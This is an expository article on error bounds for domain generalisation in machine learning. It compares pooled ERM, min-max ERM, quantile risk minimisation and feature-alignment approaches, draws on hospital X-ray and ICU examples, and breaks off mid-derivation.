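# Error bounds for domain generalisation, and what adapting at test time adds to them

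## What a guarantee for an unseen domain says

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of learning from several labelled data sources and then predicting well on a source not used in training. Theorists call each source, such as a hospital, a wildlife camera or an individual writer of product reviews, a domain (some write "environment" or "task"). Before anyone has tried a model on a new domain, they try to prove an upper limit on its expected error there, called an error bound. Researchers disagree about when useful bounds exist, and about whether a model should go on changing once it is in use on the new domain.

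Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested it on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems combined and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The 95% confidence interval for Indiana is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images had a pneumonia label.

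The 0.931 is misleading because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861. Within each system the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), and by that standard the Indiana result was not disappointing. A separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from either one. To see how much using the hospital system as a shortcut mattered, they then resampled the training data. With pneumonia in 5% of the images from each system, the AUC was 0.739 on the training systems and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Comparing the two models on held-out images from the training hospitals would therefore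 have favoured the one that did worse in Indiana.

A domain is a joint distribution $P$ of an input $x$ and a label $y$, such as the X-rays and diagnoses of one hospital's patients. Source domains supply the labelled training data, and the target domain is the unseen one where the model has to work. A predictor $f$ turns inputs into labels, and a loss $\ell$ measures how bad each mistake is. The risk of $f$ on $P$ is its expected loss, $L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictors the learner can choose from, such as all straight-line rules or all settings of the weights of one neural network. We write $n$ for the number of source domains and $m$ for the number of labelled examples from each. Real hospitals never supply equal numbers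 of examples, but assuming they do makes the formulas easier to read.

### The bound for a single domain

Suppose first that there is only one domain, and that future patients will come from it too. The learner picks a predictor with a low average loss on the $m$ training examples (the empirical risk, $\hat L_P(f)$). That average is too rosy, because the learner chose $f$ for doing well on exactly those examples. A generalisation bound limits how rosy it can be. In the version that Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, take as their starting point, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample:

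$$L_P(f)\;\le\;\hat L_P(f)+2\mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{F})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

It holds for every $f$ in the class at once, which matters because nobody can tell in advance which one the learner will end up with. The last term covers bad luck in the draw, and four times as many examples halve it. The middle term measures how rich the class is, by a quantity named Rademacher complexity. With $\ell_i(f)$ standing for the loss of $f$ on the $i$-th training example, it is

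$$\mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{F})=\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(\sigma_1\ell_1(f)+\dots+\sigma_m\ell_m(f)\big)\Big]$$

To compute it, we toss a fair coin for each training example $i$ and record the result as $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$. We then find the predictor in the class whose losses correlate best with the tosses, and average that correlation over many rounds of tossing. The tosses are random, so a class that can match them closely could have matched almost any data, and a low training error is then weak evidence of low error on new data.

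The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is an older measure of the same richness. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "ill if the temperature is above $t$" it is 1, since no choice of $t$ marks the cooler of two patients as ill and the warmer as healthy. Unlike Rademacher complexity, it does not depend on how the data are distributed. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) states that for a class of VC dimension $d$, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$. Roughly, this means the learner needs many more examples than $d$.

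Large neural networks can fit random labels perfectly, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out, and for a class of models that can do this, the complexity term alone is about 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100% or more. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true but rules nothing out.

### Why the number of domains matters

The single-domain bound covers new patients at the same hospital. Extending it to a new hospital requires some link between the hospitals that supplied data and the one that did not. The usual link is a meta-distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, a probability distribution over domains. First $n$ source domains are drawn from $\mathcal{Q}$, then $m$ examples from each, and later the target domain is drawn from the same $\mathcal{Q}$. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues,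 2017) traces this two-stage picture to Baxter's work of 1997 and 2000. For medical imaging, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) suggests thinking of $\mathcal{Q}$ as a distribution over candidate hospitals.

Sampling now happens twice, and the two samples have very different sizes. Take a fixed predictor and estimate its average risk over all hospitals from $n$ hospitals with $m$ patients each. The variance of that estimate is

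$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}[L_P(f)]}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]\big]}{nm}$$

Only the right-hand term shrinks as the number of patients grows. Suppose the error rate averages 20% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the learner has four hospitals with 10,000 patients each. Random variation among patients adds a standard error of about 0.2 points, while random variation among hospitals adds 2.5 points. The hospital figure would be the same if every hospital sent a million records.

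Rare features of hospitals cause the same problem in a cruder way. Zech and colleagues discovered only after inspecting the images by hand that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted. If one hospital in ten did that, there would be a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of a learner's five source hospitals inverted its X-rays, however many images the five supplied. This is why *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) counts domains separately from examples. It defines the domain sample complexity as the number of domains a learner must draw to do well on new ones.

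### On average, on most domains, on every domain

"Doing well on new domains" can mean at least three things, and a theorem about one may be of little use to someone who needs another.

- Low average risk: make $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}[L_P(f)]$ small.
- Low risk on most domains: find a small $t$ such that $L_P(f)\le t$ with probability at least $\alpha$ when $P$ comes from $\mathcal{Q}$.
- Low risk on the worst domain: make $\max_P L_P(f)$ small over all domains that could occur.

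Dwork and colleagues give an example that shows how they differ. A classifier with an average error of 0.25 might be perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong on every case in the rest. Its error on most domains is then 0 if $\alpha$ is 0.75 and 1 if $\alpha$ is 0.8. A health ministry that buys one model for a whole country might accept the average, but a patient who goes to one hospital gets that hospital's error rate. A small average gives some protection, but little to the worst domains. Since risks cannot be negative, an average error of 5% means that at most one domain in ten can have an error of 50% or more.

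Eastwood and colleagues argue for the middle goal because predictors that do well on average can fail badly on large groups of domains, while training for the worst case yields overcautious predictors that guard against unlikely events. They also note that the worst-case problem cannot be solved from a finite set of training domains without some restriction on how domains may differ. Their own goal also requires many source domains. A learner needs 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%, and most collections of hospital data have far fewer.

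### How domains differ

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)P(y\mid x)=P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the usual names for shifts between domains record which factor moves.

Under covariate shift the inputs change while the labelling rule $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, one hospital may have older patients than another, while a 70-year-old with given test results has the same risk at both. Changes in the inputs are easy to find in practice. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 time-varying measurements across three intensive-care datasets, one Swiss and two American. For each pair of datasets, between 18 and 29 of the measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. With more than 200,000 stays in the data, even small differences can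 be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative. Seven measurements showed a medium or large difference between the two American datasets, compared with 16 between the Swiss dataset and one American dataset and 18 between the Swiss dataset and the other. These comparisons don't establish that the labelling rule stayed fixed, which covariate shift also requires.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class look the same. In a bad winter more patients have pneumonia, but a pneumonia X-ray looks as it always did. The best prediction for a given image can still change. Suppose a shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 5.7% chance of pneumonia where 1.2% of images are positive, and a 72% chance where 34.2% are. NIH and Mount Sinai had these rates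 of positive images, but the gap between them was only partly label shift. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients on portable scanners, and the software that labelled them counted even a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive.

Under posterior drift, the labelling rule differs between domains, as when two annotators disagree about whether the same sentence is offensive. Label shift usually produces drift too, as the shadow example shows, but class frequencies fully explain that drift, which is not true of drift in general. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, pooled the records of two Dutch hospitals and applied the resulting model at a third, Amsterdam University Medical Center. For heart-surgery patients there, the model predicted an average 6.8% risk of death or return to intensive care within a week of discharge,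 but the true figure was 2.2%. Dam and colleagues point to surgical technique and local discharge protocols as likely reasons. If a model's inputs leave such things out, patients with identical records face different risks at different hospitals, and more data from the first two hospitals will not reveal the rate at the third.

### What reaches the model at test time

How much a shift increases a model's error depends on the information the model has when it predicts. At a minimum, it has only the input $x$. It may also have a description of the domain, such as an annotator's age or a sentence about the style of a set of images, or an unlabelled sample from the domain, such as last month's X-rays without diagnoses. At best, it also has a few labelled cases.

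Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, compare these situations by their Bayes risk, the lowest risk any predictor could reach with the information it has. The Bayes risk never rises as the predictor goes from having $x$ alone to also having partial information about the domain, and then full knowledge of it. If two annotators are equally common and always disagree about a sentence, the best predictor that has only the sentence is wrong half the time, while one that also has the annotator's name can always be right. This ordering applies to ideal predictors, but a real learner must work out how labels depend on the description from only $n$ descriptions, one per source domain, so the small number of domains limits it again.

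Labels from the target domain help a lot, and how much depends on how unusual the target is. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used nine intensive-care databases covering 400,000 patients. The best approach was to use the external model unchanged when there were very few labelled local patients, to refit it on them when there were more, and to train only on local data when there were many. At a children's hospital in China, where the task was to predict a kidney marker a day ahead, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match a model built on six large American and European databases. Tranchellini and colleagues saw a similar crossover in sepsis prediction. A network trained on an American dataset reached an AUC of 0.689 on a Swiss one. The same kind of network reached 0.567 when trained on 5% of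 the Swiss training data and 0.748 when trained on all of it.

Three neighbouring problems differ in who has which data, and when.

| Setting | Available during training | Arrives at the new domain | Does the model change there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from $n$ source domains | The input; in some versions also a description or an unlabelled sample | No |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data, plus data from one known target domain | More inputs from that same target | No, the fitting to the target comes first |
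| Test-time adaptation | Labelled source data | Unlabelled inputs, in batches or as a stream | Yes, either the model or its input |

Giving a model an unlabelled sample as an extra input is similar to test-time adaptation, but the model learns how to use such samples during training, with labels to correct it, and its parameters then stay fixed. Test-time adaptation usually changes the parameters after deployment by minimising a proxy loss that needs no labels, such as the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

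### Where researchers part

Defenders of pooling hold that one fixed predictor, fitted to all the merged source data, is hard to beat and has respectable error bounds. Advocates of invariance also want a fixed predictor, but one that relies on relations between input and label that hold in every source domain. Blanchard and colleagues, who first formulated the problem in 2011, favour a predictor that also takes an unlabelled sample of the new domain as input. Proponents of test-time adaptation would update the model itself on unlabelled data as they arrive. Sceptics answer that no absolute guarantee is possible without assumptions that tie the new domain to the old ones. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) gives the plainest reason: if all the observed populations are identical and the unseen one is very different, there is little reason to expect anything learned from the observed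 populations to carry over.

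## The case for one fixed predictor trained on pooled domains

The simplest way to learn from several domains is to merge their labelled data, ignore which example came from which domain, and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss on the merged set. This is called pooled empirical risk minimisation (pooled ERM). The predictor then stays fixed, whatever domain it is used on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many more elaborate methods on DomainBed, a common benchmark, and found that none reliably beat pooled ERM. Zhu and colleagues call its effectiveness a persistent puzzle. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) offer the explanation that no method can do substantially better in several broad settings.

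A simple argument shows that pooling must work once there are enough domains. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, point out that a learner could keep one patient from each source hospital and discard the rest. If the hospitals are drawn independently from the meta-distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, these $n$ patients are independent draws from the mixture of all possible hospitals, and a new patient at a new hospital is another draw from that mixture. The single-domain bound therefore applies with $n$ in place of $m$.

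Discarding nearly all the data is sometimes wasteful. Garg and colleagues consider hospitals that share one true labelling rule but mislabel patients at different rates, all below one half. A learner can train a classifier within each hospital, use it to relabel one held-out patient from that hospital, and then train a final model on the relabelled patients. This removes the noise, but only because the learner has many patients from each hospital and knows which patients share a hospital.

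### A bound on the average risk

The bound that Li and colleagues prove in *Finding lost DG* uses all the data. Write $L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}[L_P(f)]$ for the average risk over domains and $\hat L(f)$ for the average loss on the $mn$ pooled examples, with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $f$ in the class at once:

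$$L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)-\hat L(f)\;\le\;2\Big[\mathcal{R}_{n}(\mathcal{F})+\mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})\Big]+3\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(4/\delta)}$$

The proof inserts the average true risk on the $n$ source domains between the two quantities it compares:

$$L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)-\hat L(f)=\Big[L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L_{P_j}(f)\Big]+\Big[\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L_{P_j}(f)-\hat L(f)\Big]$$

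The right-hand bracket is large if the learner has overfitted to the particular patients. It is an ordinary generalisation gap for $mn$ independent examples and produces the terms in $mn$. The left-hand bracket is large if the learner has overfitted to the particular hospitals. The proof treats each hospital as a single data point, whose loss is the predictor's risk there, and repeats the same argument with $n$ points. The square roots account for random variation in the sample. Swapping one patient moves the training average by at most $1/(mn)$, whereas swapping one hospital can move it by $1/n$. With five hospitals and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 2 even with unlimited patients, so the bound is vacuous.

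Gouk and colleagues sharpen the term $\mathcal{R}_n$ in their 2024 revision of *Finding lost DG*. They toss one coin per hospital and correlate the tosses with the predictor's risk at each hospital, instead of with its loss on single patients. The new term would equal the old one if every hospital consisted of one patient recorded $m$ times, and would be at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ if all hospitals were identical, however rich the class.

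The revision also mistakenly omits the sampling term in $n$ from its high-probability bound. For a class with only one predictor, both complexities are zero, so the formula would imply that enough records from a single hospital would be enough to determine the average risk over all hospitals. The revision's bound on the expected gap, which the next argument uses, does not have this problem.

A model meant for new domains should therefore be simpler than one meant for new patients at known hospitals, because it can overfit to the training domains as well as to the examples within them. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on six image collections. The best setting for an unseen domain always penalised complexity more heavily than the best setting for the known ones. How that setting is tuned also matters. On photographs from wildlife cameras, tuning on a held-out camera location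 gave 45.4% accuracy at unseen locations, against 38.8% for tuning on held-out photographs from the training locations. On another collection, the two methods did about equally well, at 80.4% and 80.5%.

### What a rival has to beat

A learner's excess risk is the average risk of the predictor it picks minus that of $f^*$, the best predictor in the class. For pooled ERM, the expected excess risk is at most the sum of the two complexity terms, because the predictor it picks never has a higher training loss than $f^*$. For typical classes, this bound shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt{n}$.

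Gouk and colleagues then prove a lower bound for any learner that sees the same data and outputs one predictor from the same class. Every such learner has an excess risk of at least order $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt{n}$ on some covariate-shift problem, and pooled ERM achieves that rate. The proof uses two extreme kinds of problem. If all hospitals are identical, the learner faces ordinary learning with $mn$ examples. If each hospital is one patient repeated $m$ times, it has only $n$ useful examples. Known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply to both cases, and combining them gives the result.

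Two bounds can shrink at the same rate and still differ by a large constant factor. Suppose the complexity of the class on $k$ examples is $c/\sqrt{k}$. The upper bound for pooled ERM is then $c\,(1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt{n})$, and the lower bound for all learners is about a tenth of that. The bounds therefore don't rule out a learner with a tenth of the excess risk, which pooled ERM would need a hundred times as many domains to match, although Gouk and colleagues describe the constants as relatively close. Real hospitals also aren't identical or made up of one repeated patient, so another learner could still do better on the problems that occur in practice.

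Other methods also cannot improve much on pooled ERM when we restrict how domains differ. Suppose no predictor's risk can differ by more than $\sigma$ between any two domains. The excess risk of pooled ERM is then at most $2\mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})+\sigma$, which is useful when there are few domains and they resemble each other. Now suppose that no case is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another. The bound becomes $2\rho\,\mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})$ plus $(\rho-1)$ times the training loss, with no separate term for the number of domains. A model with zero training loss, fitted to enough data from a single hospital, would then work at every hospital. But $\rho$ is infinite if one hospital treats infants and another never does. Gouk and colleagues prove lower bounds for both settings that again leave little room to improve on pooled ERM.

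A rival can do better only with knowledge about the problem that the data do not supply. Gouk and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits placed in a larger empty frame, where each of the 1,369 possible positions is a domain. They kept the number of training images constant and varied only the number of positions. A convolutional network that is insensitive to position by design needed very few positions, as long as the digits were seldom rotated as well. A fully connected network approached its best performance much more slowly as positions were added. Both networks were trained with pooled ERM, and the difference came from the hypothesis class. The guarantee requires every predictor in the class to have the right insensitivity from the start, so it does not cover a learner that uses the training domains to search a larger class for predictors with that insensitivity.

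### From the average to most domains

Li and colleagues go from the average to most domains with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far above its mean. If the risk of $f$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across domains, then for any share $\kappa$,

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\Big[L_P(f)\ge\mu+s\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}\Big]\le\kappa$$

With an average error of 20% and a standard deviation $s$ of 5 points, at most one hospital in ten has an error of 35% or more. But $s$ is unknown, so Li and colleagues replace $s^2$ with the average error $\mu$, which is an upper limit on $s^2$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. For an average error of 5%, the resulting bound is only that at most one hospital in ten has an error of 72% or more. This is weaker than the earlier limit of 50%, which needs no estimate of the spread. Cantelli's inequality is therefore useful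 only to someone who can estimate the spread between hospitals, which takes many hospitals.

Eastwood and colleagues train a predictor to do well on most domains by quantile risk minimisation, which minimises the risk level that the predictor stays below on a share $\alpha$ of domains. At $\alpha=0.5$ this is the risk on the median domain, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the risk on the worst domain. Their algorithm replaces the predictor's risk on each of the $n$ source domains with a small bell curve, combines the curves into one distribution, and adjusts the predictor to lower the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution. Because the curves have tails, the estimated quantile can exceed the worst risk seen in training. They prove that the estimate becomes accurate for all predictors at once as the number of domains and the number of examples in each both grow.

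In experiments by Eastwood and colleagues on a chemistry dataset with 44,930 training domains, pooled ERM had the lowest average test loss of any method, 0.051, but its loss on the worst test domain was 16.0. Quantile risk minimisation with $\alpha=0.99$ had an average loss of 0.053 and a worst-domain loss of 7.2. On photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing, quantile risk minimisation with $\alpha=0.9$ improved the average loss as well, from 1.31 to 0.98. They warn that the 48 test cameras may be a biased sample.

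### How many domains a learner needs

Pooled ERM can fail to achieve low risk on most domains even with unlimited data. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor that has an error of 0.3 on every domain with one that has an error of 0 on half of the domains and 0.5 on the rest. The uneven predictor has the lower average error, 0.25, so pooled ERM selects it. If the domains are hospitals, half of them get a model that is wrong half the time. With four source hospitals, pooled ERM picks the uneven predictor 69% of the time (whenever at most two of the four belong to the bad half), and this figure approaches 100% as hospitals are added.

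Dwork and colleagues instead use min–max ERM, which estimates each predictor's error separately on each source domain and picks the predictor whose worst error is smallest. With four hospitals and accurate estimates, it chooses the uneven predictor only if all four belong to the good half, which happens with a probability of about 6%. Someone who cares only about average error would still want the uneven predictor, so the example is an argument against pooled ERM only if the error at each hospital matters separately.

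Their formal goal uses an error threshold $t$ and a margin $\eta$ (which they write as $\alpha$). They assume that some predictor in the class has error at most $t-\eta$ on every domain. A class is domain-learnable if, from finitely many domains and examples, a learner can find a predictor whose error exceeds $t$ on at most a small share $\gamma$ of domains. The learner must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the meta-distribution.

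The number of domains needed depends on which combinations of success and failure the predictors can produce across domains. For example, with two hospitals as the domains, a threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1, an error below 0.2 is a pass and an error above 0.3 is a fail.

| Predictor | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $f_2$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $f_3$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
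| $f_4$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every combination of pass and fail occurs at hospitals A and B, so the class shatters this pair, and knowing that a predictor passes at B doesn't tell us whether it passes at A. Without $f_3$, any predictor that passes at B would also pass at A, and the class would no longer shatter the pair. The domain shattering dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters at the given threshold and margin. It is zero if every predictor passes on every domain, and at most one if all domains are similar enough, even when the class is very rich.

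The guarantee for min–max ERM follows in two steps. Since some predictor does well everywhere, the one that min–max ERM picks must have an error below $t-\eta$ on every source domain, provided the error estimates are accurate. It could have passed there by luck. A predictor that fails on a share $\gamma$ of all domains has a probability of $(1-\gamma)^n$ of passing on all $n$ sources, and a class with many predictors gives luck many chances. The chances that count are the distinct patterns of pass and fail, and there are at most about $n^{O(D\log n)}$ of those. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains on which the chosen predictor's error exceeds $t$ is therefore at most

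$$O\!\left(\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of domains halves this share. In Li and colleagues' bound, halving the terms in $n$ takes four times as many domains.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no learner can reduce the share of failures below the order of $(D+\log(1/\delta))/n$, even if it is given each source domain's exact distribution and may output a predictor from outside the class. This lower bound nearly matches the upper bound, but it concerns a somewhat stricter threshold, and its proof adds a few domains to the family, some with flipped labels. Without such additions, the lower bound can fail. For example, if no two domains share any inputs, one predictor can be the best on all of them, and the learner could output it without any data.

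The domain shattering dimension of a class with VC dimension $d$ is at most $O(d\log(1/\eta))$, whatever the domains are. If a class shatters $k$ domains, it contains $2^k$ predictors, any two of which differ in error by more than $\eta$ on at least one domain. A sample of about $k/\eta^2$ examples from each domain is enough to distinguish these predictors, so the class can label the combined sample in $2^k$ different ways. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in only about $(eN/d)^d$ ways, which limits $k$. So any class that is learnable on one domain is also learnable across domains, provided one of its predictors does well on all of them.

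The logarithm is necessary. Rules that apply a cut-off to temperature have VC dimension 1, but Dwork and colleagues construct domains on which the error of such a rule repeatedly rises above 0.3 and falls below it as the cut-off moves, in a different pattern on each domain. Shattering more domains takes more of these swings, and the swings become smaller. In their construction, these rules shatter four domains at a margin of one percentage point and seven at a tenth of a percentage point.

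The dimension is hard to compute in practice, so a hospital network cannot easily find out how many members it needs. A later paper, *Rural Readiness*, improves on Dwork and colleagues' sample complexity and also covers domains that an adversary chooses.

### Mixtures of known domains, and beyond them

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, replace the random draw of domains with an opponent. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks a predictor. The opponent then picks a mixture of a fixed set of domains, for example 60% of hospital A's patients and 40% of hospital B's, and the learner's loss is its predictor's risk on that mixture. The possible mixtures form the convex hull of the domains. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight.

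In this game, pooled ERM means refitting after each round to everything seen so far. Its regret grows only as $\log T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero, and no learner can achieve a better rate, even with full knowledge of the domains in the mixtures. The proof needs a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, as in ridge regression, so it doesn't cover deep neural networks. Min–max ERM also has a guarantee inside the hull, because its risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the source domains and so never exceeds the worst of them.

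To model extrapolation, Rosenfeld and colleagues let some weights be slightly negative. The opponent might play 1.2 times hospital A minus 0.2 times hospital B, which exaggerates whatever sets A apart. Subtracting one bowl-shaped loss from another can leave many separate dips, and finding the lowest is hard. If the opponent moves after seeing the predictor, no learner can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. If the opponent commits to all its moves in advance, this guarantee is possible but NP-hard to achieve, so no efficient algorithm can provide it unless P = NP. A learner with unlimited computing power could keep regret to the order of $\sqrt T$ by adding random noise to pooled ERM, and no learner can improve on that rate. Extrapolation therefore requires far more computation but only moderately more data.

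This result is less useful for a frozen model, because the learner in the game refits after every round with full knowledge of the losses. When one new domain follows $t$ earlier ones, the opponent can force any learner to add regret of order $1/t$, and pooled ERM adds no more than that.

### What these results assume

Every guarantee here except the online game's assumes that the source domains and the target are independent draws from the same meta-distribution. This assumption can easily fail. Dwork and colleagues, for example, want to apply research from well-funded flagship hospitals in remote communities, but the hospitals that supply research data are not a random sample of the places that need the model. The online game does not need random draws, but it requires every new domain to be a reweighting of known ones.

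The results also need one predictor that is good enough in every domain. Dwork and colleagues assume that one exists. The bound on the average risk holds without this assumption, even under posterior drift, because its proof does not require domains to share a labelling rule. But it guarantees only that pooled ERM comes close to the best fixed predictor, which may be poor. For example, when two annotators always disagree, more data will not help a predictor that sees only the sentence.

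Both lower bounds apply to learners that fix one predictor before they see the new domain. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a learner could need fewer source domains than the shattering dimension requires if it may modify its predictor using unlabelled samples from the new domain.

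## The case for a fixed predictor built on what domains share

Pooled ERM uses any pattern that lowers the average training loss, including shortcuts such as the hospital system an X-ray came from. Advocates of invariance would rely only on what the source domains share, because it is more likely to hold in the next domain, but they disagree about what should be shared. Some want features with the same distribution in every domain, so that nobody could tell from the features which hospital an image came from. Others want features with the same relation to the label in every domain, even if the distribution of the features varies.

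### Bounds from how far apart two domains are

The case for matching distributions starts from a bound for domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a source domain $S$ with labels and a target domain $T$ with few or none. For two-class problems and every predictor $f$ in the hypothesis class, they proved that

$$L_T(f)\;\le\;L_S(f)+\Delta(S,T)+\lambda$$

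Here $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, $L_S+L_T$, that any single predictor in the class can achieve on the two domains. The divergence $\Delta$ measures how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart. To compute it, we mix equal numbers of source and target inputs and look for the rule that best guesses which domain each input came from. If that rule has error rate $e$, then $\Delta=1-2e$, which is 0 when the rule can only guess and 1 when it is always right. The rules allowed are those that mark the inputs on which two predictors in the class disagree. (Ben-David and colleagues define the divergence as twice this number and halve it in the bound.)

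To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the predictor that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $f^*$ plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. That share is at most $\Delta$ larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. On a source input they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most $L_S(f)+L_S(f^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, a source error of 5%, a domain classifier that is wrong 40% of the time and a $\lambda$ of 4% give a target error of at most 29%.

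Unlabelled samples from both domains are enough to estimate $\Delta$ if the class has a finite VC dimension. Estimating $\lambda$ usually takes some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, and if $\lambda$ is large, the bound is large even when $\Delta$ is small.

On raw images the bound is often vacuous. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital system misclassified fewer than 0.1% of images, so for a class rich enough to contain it, $\Delta$ between NIH and Mount Sinai is above 0.99. But the bound also applies to features. An encoder $g$ can turn each input into a feature vector $z=g(x)$, from which a classifier predicts the label. This suggests training the encoder to make the domains hard to tell apart using $z$, while keeping the source error low. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this by training a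 second network to identify the domain from the features and training the encoder to make that network less accurate.

### Unseen domains near mixtures of the sources

In domain generalisation there is no target data to align. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, replace the target with the nearest mixture of source domains. The probability of any set of inputs under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities under the sources, so two mixtures can never be further apart than the two most different sources. Call that largest distance $\varepsilon$, and let $\gamma$ be the distance from the unseen domain $U$ to the nearest mixture, in which source $j$ has weight $\pi_j$. If all domains share one labelling rule, then

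$$L_U(f)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_jL_{P_j}(f)+\gamma+\varepsilon$$

If the labelling rules differ, the bound has a further term for the difference between the rule in $U$ and the rule in the mixture. The learner has no data from $U$, so it cannot measure $\gamma$, but it can reduce the source errors and $\varepsilon$. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore train an encoder against one domain classifier per source, each of which tries to separate its source from the others.

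This is a weaker argument for alignment than it seems. When domains share a labelling rule, a predictor's risk on a mixture is exactly the weighted average of its risks on the sources, so the bound also holds without $\varepsilon$. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound that has no such term:

$$L_U(f)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_jL_{P_j}(f)+K\,W_1\Big(U,\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_jP_j\Big)$$

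The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with distance. The distance must count changes in labels as well as features, since otherwise two domains with identical features and opposite labels would be at distance zero. Aligning the sources helps only if the same encoder also brings the unseen domain closer to their mixtures, which the training data cannot confirm.

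### Aligned features can force errors

Aligning features across domains does harm when class frequencies differ between them. Suppose an encoder made the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai indistinguishable. Any classifier that used its features would label the same share of images positive at both sites, although the true shares are 1.2% and 34.2%. A classifier's error rate is at least the gap between the share it labels positive and the true share, so its error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 33 percentage points, compared with 35.4 for a model that labelled every image negative.

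Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound that also covers partial alignment. Let $d_Y$ be the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains and $d_Z$ the distance between their feature distributions, both measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. For two classes and $d_Y\ge d_Z$,

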